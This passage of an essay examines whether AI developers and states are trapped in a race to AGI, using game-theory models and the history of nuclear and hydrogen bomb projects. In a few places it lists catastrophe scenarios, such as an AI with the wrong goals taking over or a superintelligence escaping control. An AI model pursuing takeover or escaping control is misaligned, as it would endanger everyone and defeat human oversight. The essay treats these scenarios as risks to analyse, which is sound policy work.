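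The advisers have interests of their own. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving from the same funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, to help design Claude's character. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the wider movement has grown too close to the companies. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and 80,000 Hours is far from an uncritical recruiter. But applicants should want evidence from someone without such ties when people with friends, spouses or shares at a company judge it to be the lesser evil.

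Employees can sometimes change a company from inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier AI companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. In the other two, Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, both after leaving OpenAI.

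## The case against racing

Some people refuse to help build a technology even when they expect it to arrive anyway. Shortly after the Second World War, a researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere "with sufficient effort", so he could "only protest pro forma".

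### Refusing to help

Wiener accepted that others would supply his paper if he refused, but he did not think this justified supplying it himself. He did not want to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples". He also said he did not expect to publish future work that "irresponsible militarists" could misuse. That decision may have mattered more than withholding the old paper, because a company cannot get a result elsewhere if nobody has found it yet. He drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions. A few hundred refusals might delay a missile project by years, although a single one would have almost no effect.

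In *Pure Science*, published in a Trotskyist newspaper that April, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and conceded that some of Wiener's critics had the more consistent logic. Wiener soon gave those critics another argument. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new automatic machines, and that trying to do so would only leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

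Altman and Amodei later founded companies on much the same premise, whereas Wiener advised scientists to explain the machines to the public and to work in fields far from war, such as physiology. He thought power always ends up with the most unscrupulous people. If so, the engineer's scruples hardly matter. This is a good answer to the lesser-evil defence wherever the customer controls how the product is used. The engineer with the drone offer, for example, could insist on better tests, but she could not choose whom the army attacks.

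Joseph Weizenbaum was an MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he attacked the belief that technology advances regardless of what people choose, because those who hold it stop feeling responsible for what they build. He did not deny that AI was possible. A Just Tech piece of the same title summarises his distinction between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes human judgement. By this distinction, an engineer who says the race forces her to continue is treating a matter for human judgement as a calculation.

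Weizenbaum also told a story, recorded in the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason*, about scientists who tried to offer a lesser evil. They wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. The United States scattered mines and sensors along North Vietnam's supply routes, but it also went on bombing.

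In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed that whole societies give up the most dangerous parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, even if this meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He feared that the products of these technologies would copy themselves, so that one accident could spread everywhere, and that small groups could cause one with knowledge alone.

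Joy noted that earlier weapons of mass destruction came mostly from government laboratories, whereas these technologies were being developed almost exclusively by companies, for profit. The Manhattan Project's scientists had faced a wartime enemy, but now people were driven by "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know". An arms treaty would leave companies with all their reasons to continue. Inspectors would have to enter commercial laboratories and see trade secrets, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He told an interviewer that he doubted anyone could restrain commercial development, according to a press report on the website of IATP, an agricultural policy institute.

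His hopeful example was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Creating the weapons would have taken an enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. That others would probably follow was therefore a reason to stop, because the leader would have done the hardest work for them. The same may be true of AI, since rivals can copy published methods, steal models or train their own on a leader's output.

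Kurzweil, whose predictions first alarmed Joy, shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that abandoning broad fields would push them underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation and only "less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have the expertise. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003), he told a House of Representatives committee that giving up nanotechnology would require a "totalitarian scenario". Max More, a philosopher who also replied to Joy, observed in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are relatively easy to detect.

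Kurzweil's own alternative includes computer-assisted surveillance by the police, so it is intrusive too. But his objection is strong against a ban on anything a few people can do in a small laboratory. Frontier AI is different for now, because training a leading model takes huge data centres of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This difference will shrink as costs fall. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that reaching the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1 million in six years. Inspectors could begin by watching the largest data centres, but to stop anyone from reaching the same capability for decades, they might eventually need the powers Kurzweil feared.

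### How belief in a race feeds it

Opponents of racing argue that a rival's plans are partly a response to the racers' own, not the fixed fact that racers take them to be. When one government announces that it must dominate AI, officials in another country see a threat and spend more on chips and models. The first government then cites that spending as proof that it was right to hurry.

Each part of this loop has happened in recent years. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony", as Abiri recounts. In May 2024 China set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Later that year a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan to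 "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in April President Xi Jinping urged Communist Party officials to master high-end chips and basic software.

This sequence does not prove that each step caused the next. China had created two chip funds before the restrictions, and Xi told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in AI. Some rivalry would exist without any American announcements, whatever China's ultimate aims. But a country that can no longer buy the best chips has a much stronger reason to make its own, so the restrictions, at least, probably did add to China's efforts to do so.

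A race can also outlast the fear that began it. Joy recalls that J. Robert Oppenheimer led the effort to build the atomic bomb because Hitler might get one. After Germany surrendered, some physicists felt the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy thinks the project went on mainly because it had built up momentum.

A rival's response is central to the argument of *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They say racers see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The philosophers lower the score for a race between both countries from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers, and score the outcomes for one country as follows:

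| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, but this guarantees that it is the better choice only if the country's decision has no effect on the rival's. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the country races and 50% likely when it holds back, racing scores 1.3 on average and holding back scores 1.5. With these scores, holding back is better whenever it lowers the chance of the rival racing by more than 33 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold matters little. Katja Grace, another critic of racing, also questions whether AI competition has this structure. Still, the example shows why a country should consider its influence on the rival even if it accepts the racers' ranking of the outcomes.

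Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race. A country also can't influence a rival that doesn't see what it is doing, so a government that quietly slows its own work risks falling behind without gaining any influence.

### Who gains from the argument

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the race argument persists largely because it is useful to powerful people. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Companies that want less oversight have an interest in spreading this belief, which also gives politicians a simple story.

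His examples include the advice companies gave the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state AI laws could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

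Companies have used the same argument for other purposes. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites, included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI has said that rules on using copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. Such rules might slow OpenAI's research, but they would also require it to pay for material it wants to use for free.

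A self-serving argument may still be sound. Fifty different sets of state rules could slow American developers down, even though the companies saying so would save money without them. Not everyone who favors racing wants deregulation, either. Amodei, who believes that democracies must stay ahead of China, publicly opposed the moratorium on state rules. Still, the companies' interest is a good reason to check their premises. Abiri examines three that the argument needs: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that the lead adds more security than hasty development takes away.

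His evidence is strongest on the first. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Judging by the 2026 Stanford index, the lead may have stopped shrinking since then.

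If countries can catch up within a year or so, the United States could presumably regain a lead as well as lose one, which weakens the argument that the leader cannot delay with a rival so close behind. The exception would be a lead that keeps growing because AI has taken over AI research. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race "the most dangerous fiction", finds it plausible that a leader could at some point keep its advantage indefinitely, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

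Abiri is less convincing when he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Tesla earned large sums by selling emission credits to other carmakers, but a rule requiring AI companies to test their models would give no company a similar source of income. Still, a modest rule may slow development very little, in which case the race is no reason to oppose it.

### Cooperation, deterrence and cheating

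Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want countries to cooperate on AI instead of racing, and perhaps to use "carefully crafted deterrence measures". They think this would deliver most of what racers want with much less risk.

They also argue that winning is worth less than racers suppose. They list five possible catastrophes: AI with the wrong goals takes over, someone uses obedient AI to seize power, a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI, repeated disruptions cause society to collapse, or competition leads people to gradually hand over control. Making AI do what its developers intend prevents only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a race uses up the time needed to make them.

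Racing also leaves less time for technical safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Tests also lose much of their value, because a developer can do little about evidence that its model is dangerous if stopping would mean losing the race. And the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage, since that might take a lead of many levels of capability instead of one. A rival that fell behind could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres.

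The threat of such attacks could deter a country from racing, because the country would expect to lose its data centres before it won. But the threat works only if each side can tell what the other is building, and a mistake could start the preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. Cooperation, which they also propose, is safer.

Racers reply that a rival can sign an agreement and break it in secret. Abiri reports that the US government has rejected strict international limits on frontier models because it expects authoritarian competitors to ignore them. The later history of Joy's own example supports this worry. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a vast programme to make them. The convention had no inspection system, and AI might be hard to inspect as well. Joy noted that checking becomes harder the more forbidden work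 resembles permitted work. A data centre training a banned model looks much like one training a legal model.

How much cheating matters depends on how much a cheat could gain. If a decisive advantage requires a very large lead, the cheat would have to hide a very large project for a long time, and inspectors or spies would have a good chance of finding it. If a few months' lead at the right moment is enough, one hidden data centre could be disastrous. Even then, the alternative to an imperfect agreement is a race in which nobody has promised to hold back. An agreement that halved the rival's efforts would still give both sides more time for safety research, as long as the honest side could discover the cheating early enough to respond.

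## Are competitors really trapped?

A rival's temptation to break an agreement depends on what it could gain by racing alone. People who think competitors are trapped usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. If they are right, each side would cheat whenever it thought it could get away with it. Several critics of racing think AI is closer to a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will.

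### How danger changes the game

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race, without knowing what the other has decided. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Racing is the better choice against a country that holds back (4 against 3) and also against a country that races (2 against 1). In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

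Suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe worth 0 to both countries, with probability 0.3 if one country races and 0.5 if both do. Racing alone is now worth 2.8 on average, less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. But if its rival races, racing is worth 1.0 on average and holding back only 0.7, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too. The risk of catastrophe has turned the game into a trust dilemma.

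If the probability of catastrophe when both competitors race is 0.7 instead of 0.5, racing each other is worth only 0.6 to each. Each then does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither is trapped.

| One country's average score | No catastrophe | Two racers: 50% risk | Two racers: 70% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
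| Both race | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the trust dilemma, each country has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. With the scores in the middle column, it should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that the other will. Inspection is also easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it only has to reassure countries that want to keep the agreement, not catch countries that want to break it.

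A catastrophe changes the game only if a country's own choice affects how likely it is. If the chance were 50% whatever either country did, every score in the first column would halve, and racing would still be the better choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that when the harm from failure falls on every player whatever happens, they race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". So a government has no selfish reason to hold back if it thinks its restraint would reduce neither the chance of superintelligence nor the danger from it.

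### How much danger is enough?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, work out where one game turns into the other. The first country to build AGI gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the cautious one still has a probability x of getting there first, which is less than one half. Any acceleration costs both countries c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

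(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, which is the increase in its chance of coming first multiplied by the extra value of first place over second. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race. If it is 2, each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

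The RAND report's title is therefore more definite than its result. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have ways to check on each other. In their model, racing is always the best response to another country's racing, because one accelerating country already creates all of the danger. But a country might respond differently if it thought a second racer would greatly increase the danger.

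*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler rule. If W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe, nobody is tempted to build superintelligence alone once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post responds to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who thinks agreements on AGI cannot work the way nuclear deterrence does. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them. But Ash argues that if AGI is as dangerous as its critics fear, building it is the same as using it, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate when its rival builds. He concludes that holding back makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Under the post's rule, the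 threshold is that high only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, which is hard to believe when the catastrophe is human extinction.

The post is also right that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. But the harm from losing strongly affects how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. In the post's model, with catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a country facing exactly a 10% risk of catastrophe should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will. At a 20% risk, it needs to be about 44% confident. If losing would be as bad as the catastrophe, which is roughly how Treasury Secretary Bessent talks about a Chinese victory, the required confidence at a 20% risk rises to 80%. Ash's worry therefore makes the trust dilemma much harder to escape, though it doesn't turn the race into a prisoner's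 dilemma.

One reader of the post objected that the prize may look larger to the people in charge, because an ageing leader might see fast superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government officials are not yet thinking about this, but heads of AI companies very well might be. If so, the same risk could leave governments in a trust dilemma and companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

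### Cutting safety to win

Besides racing or holding back, a developer can race a little more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

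A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams do not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and a team will accept almost any risk that improves its own chances.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of μ / (en), or 1 if that is lower. Here n is the number of teams, e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning, and μ is how much capability varies between teams. When μ is large, a team gains little by reducing safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous, but a given cut in safety still improves its chances by the same amount.

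With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when every team knows where the others stand. The strongest team then always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If it were any safer, the runner-up could overtake it by taking a risk worth taking. With full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams that knew nothing about where they stood would both have been perfectly safe, since neither could tell that the race was close.

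Armstrong and colleagues find that extra competitors add danger in most cases, and they recommend merging teams where possible. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the general concern about extra competitors, finding that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

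These results weaken the case for founding a new AI company as the lesser evil, because even a careful founder adds a competitor. They are not conclusive, though. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all teams want the same things and cannot influence one another by example, whereas Amodei's race to the top depends on such influence.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once. Real companies and governments make new decisions every few months, so they can threaten to speed up if a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits forever.

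Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety research, even though they care only about profit. In between, racing and keeping pace are both stable, as in a trust dilemma.

To explain the boundaries, suppose a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own models improve and shrink at rate β as its rival's improve. If both firms speed up, each gains only α − β, so a moderate danger is enough to make them prefer pacing together. But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm loses β either way and gains the full α by speeding up, so only a greater danger will make it slow down.

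If g is the speed of safety research and the firms' top speed is 1, the firms can pace together once racing carries a disaster rate of (1 − g)(α − β), but racing remains stable up to a rate of (1 − g)α. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, these rates are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slowed down to let its rival catch up would lower the value of its own business by about 1.5% if the rival always raced. The loss is small, but a firm that only wants profit will not accept it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

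Faster safety research also helps, because firms that limit their development to its pace give up less growth. Funding this research could therefore make each model safer and reduce the loss of growth enough for competitors to keep restraining themselves.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its new models for a year before releasing them, it can race for that long before its rival notices and responds, and by then it has a lasting lead. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it.

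This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger, but the two results concern different kinds of information. A company is more tempted to sprint when it knows how close a rival is, but it can hold back more safely if it knows whether the rival has started to sprint. An inspector could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how capable its models were, which would provide the useful information and withhold much of the harmful kind.

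Threats may work less well as AGI gets closer. In a repeated version of the RAND model, countries earn money from ordinary AI until one of them reaches AGI, which ends the game. While AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the two countries can keep each other cautious by threatening to race, as long as they earn more when both are careful than when both rush. If AGI could arrive in the next round, losing those earnings matters little compared with the prize for getting there first. Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI is the same in every round. If it rises over time, as seems likely, an agreement would be under most strain when it was most needed, unless the countries had also come to believe the danger outweighed the prize.

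### When regulation helps

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate many moves ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful. Each team either follows safety precautions or ignores them to develop faster, and the winner of the race takes a large prize. A team that has ignored precautions may suffer a disaster and lose what it has won.

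Suppose reckless teams develop 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. When the prize is large and the race is short, the model has three ranges:

| Chance of disaster for a reckless winner | What teams end up doing | What would benefit them all most |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore precautions | Ignoring precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore precautions | Following precautions |
| Above 78% | Follow precautions | Following precautions |

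Regulation helps in the middle range, between 33% and 78%. There, a reckless team usually beats a careful one to the whole prize, so others copy it even though they would all do better with precautions. Above 78% the rules are unnecessary, and below 33% they delay benefits that are worth the risk. In a long race, teams depend more on what they earn along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later paper using the same model, describes how a reckless team also risks being found out and losing its customers. Han and colleagues find that in some long races teams are too cautious, and society would gain if they took more risks.

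The lower figure of 33% would be a bad guide to frontier AI, because the calculation assumes that a disaster only makes the reckless teams lose their winnings. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, rules would be worth having at a far lower risk. The calculation is more useful for showing that regulators need to know roughly how dangerous a technology is, and how long the race will last, before they can tell whether competition is pushing developers into bad choices.

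### Leaders and laggards

Most of these models treat the competitors as equals, but a country that is behind has more reason to take risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontrunner with a laggard. In its model, each country can race or pause to make the technology safe, and a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A country that pauses is less likely to finish first but still can, because it can build superintelligence later.

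The outcome depends on the ratio between the harm of a catastrophe and the benefit of a safe victory. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure what superintelligence requires, the formulas give a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it when the ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does.

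Suppose one country has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both acted alike. Once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, the leader will pause even if the other country races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard will not join the pause until that ratio reaches about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The country that is behind may therefore have the least to gain from an agreement, and the leader might have to offer it something, such as a share of the benefits.

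A laboratory experiment gives this some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simple race became more willing to take unsafe steps when they were behind. The researchers had not planned to test for this effect, and unsafe players endangered only themselves, so people who could destroy everyone might be more careful. But the result fits Hinton's account of how Google came to release its chatbots.

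If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the formulas predict that both countries will pause, whether or not one of them has this lead. Neither the United States nor China has paused. Their leaders may think the risk is much lower than 15%, or they may not make decisions as the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including the first AI safety summit and the founding of government safety institutes. The statements American officials made in September 2026 suggest the opposite. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

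### Racing against one's own interest

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care above all about survival. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres before the project was finished.

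The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, they argue. First, China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race against it. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely because the data centres would be so large. Third, China might think it could still win, but that requires a very close race, in which the United States would not have the lead it wanted to use for safety work. Espionage makes the choice worse. If the project is easy to steal from, the United States gains no lasting advantage, but making theft impossible would give China more reason to attack.

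If the racers' assumptions are right, loss of control also becomes more likely. A country gains a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too quickly for others to catch up, and its researchers would then have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Even if they kept control of the system, the few people in charge could use it against their fellow citizens, as Amodei also fears. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect.

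Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their table appears to print these last two scores in reverse order, but only this reading fits their description.) With these numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

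The low figure comes from the assumption, built into the scores, that mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome and that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman's own example of a rational state is less encouraging. The state believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with equally bad results. If the state wants only to survive, it will build, unless an agreement brings the 20% below 10%.

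They also say that any "non-negligible" danger is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. That claim is too strong, because in the worked example at the start, racing alone stays attractive until the racer's chance of causing a catastrophe reaches 25%. Their argument works better for a government that wants only security, since it would not value world domination at 4, but some racers clearly do want dominance.

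If racing is so dangerous even for the winner, we need another explanation for why people race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what their incentives reward. If chess champions played chess at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, it would not be a chess tournament, and any player who wanted a prize would be making a mistake. Similarly, companies and governments can hurry to build AI even when hurrying is not the best selfish choice.

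Her title refers to cities competing to pull wooden horses through their gates. Each wants to get the treasure first, but a horse may be full of enemy soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in is not a good reason to do the same. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on persuading competitors to slow down. Both excuses require the incentives to reward speed, and people may hurry even when the incentives don't.

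In a 2023 article for Time, Grace wrote that whether competitors are really trapped depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much each extra racer adds to the danger, and how the others respond. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them considers sprinting because Bob might, and he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob. This is the lesser-evil defence, and it fails if the ice is likely to break under either of them.

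### What the models assume

Nobody has measured the scores in any of these models. As the worked example shows, small changes to the scores can turn one game into another, so a writer who prefers racing or restraint can usually find numbers to support it. The scores also depend on whose interests they describe. Grace points out that most people hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame or fortune may care a lot. An executive may be in a prisoner's dilemma over profits and prestige even if the public would gain nothing from either company's victory.

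The players' beliefs about the risk matter more than the risk itself. Suppose one country thinks a lone racer has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its rival thinks the chance is 10%. In the worked example, the rival values racing alone at 3.6 and will race whatever the first country does. The first country knows this and races too, because racing against a racer is worth 1.0 to it and holding back is worth only 0.7. Its fear of catastrophe doesn't prevent a race unless its rival shares that fear. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks alike, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

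A country that discovers alarming behaviour in its own AI may therefore have a selfish reason to tell its rival, although competitors in a race usually prefer to keep their research secret. The warning channel between Washington and Beijing that Bessent announced in November could help if each side believes what the other reports. Company leaders already admit some danger. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". These different estimates could mean that the leaders face different games in the game-theory sense.

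The models also treat each country as one person with settled aims. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI, but American companies have so far mostly decided this for themselves. Roussel and colleagues mention smaller contests inside a country, such as two parties competing for the presidency every four years. A president might gain votes by promising to beat China, even if the country would be safer with a pause. China's leaders would also have to consider whether the next president would keep an agreement that the current one had signed.

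## Do rivals really go ahead?

In the game-theory models, each player knows what its rival can do. Governments usually have to guess, and they have often guessed wrong. The futility claim holds only if a rival is able and willing to build the technology, and would do so almost as soon even if others held back.

### Four weapons races

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and its army started a uranium project that year.

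In 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project stayed small. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The American project spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. British intelligence had decided by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer evidence. An American team found that evidence in November among a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

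Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned at the end of 1944. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he had joined because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he learned that the Germans had given up, he had no reason to stay. Hardly anyone followed him, although the supposed race with Germany was why many of his colleagues had started. He recalled that some stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would end the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

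The Manhattan Project had lacked a rival, but it helped to create one in the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Spies supplied the details. Stalin ordered an all-out effort after Hiroshima, and the bomb his scientists tested in August 1949 was a copy of an American one. Without the American example, they would probably have built a bomb eventually, but they would not have had one by 1949.

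That test led Washington to consider the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Most of them responded to the argument that the Soviets might build one first, writing that American work would not deter the Soviets and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic ones. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon.

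On 31 January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in a meeting of about seven minutes with three senior officials. He asked whether the Russians could build one. The officials said yes, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

The officials were right about the Russians. Andrei Sakharov had worked out a design in 1948, and the Soviets tested it in August 1953, nine months after the first large American test, and a more powerful type in 1955. The West knew of the tests at once but learned only decades later how early the work had begun. In his memoirs, published in 1990, Sakharov wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is the strongest case for the futility claim, because a scientist from the rival's own programme confirmed that it would have gone ahead anyway.

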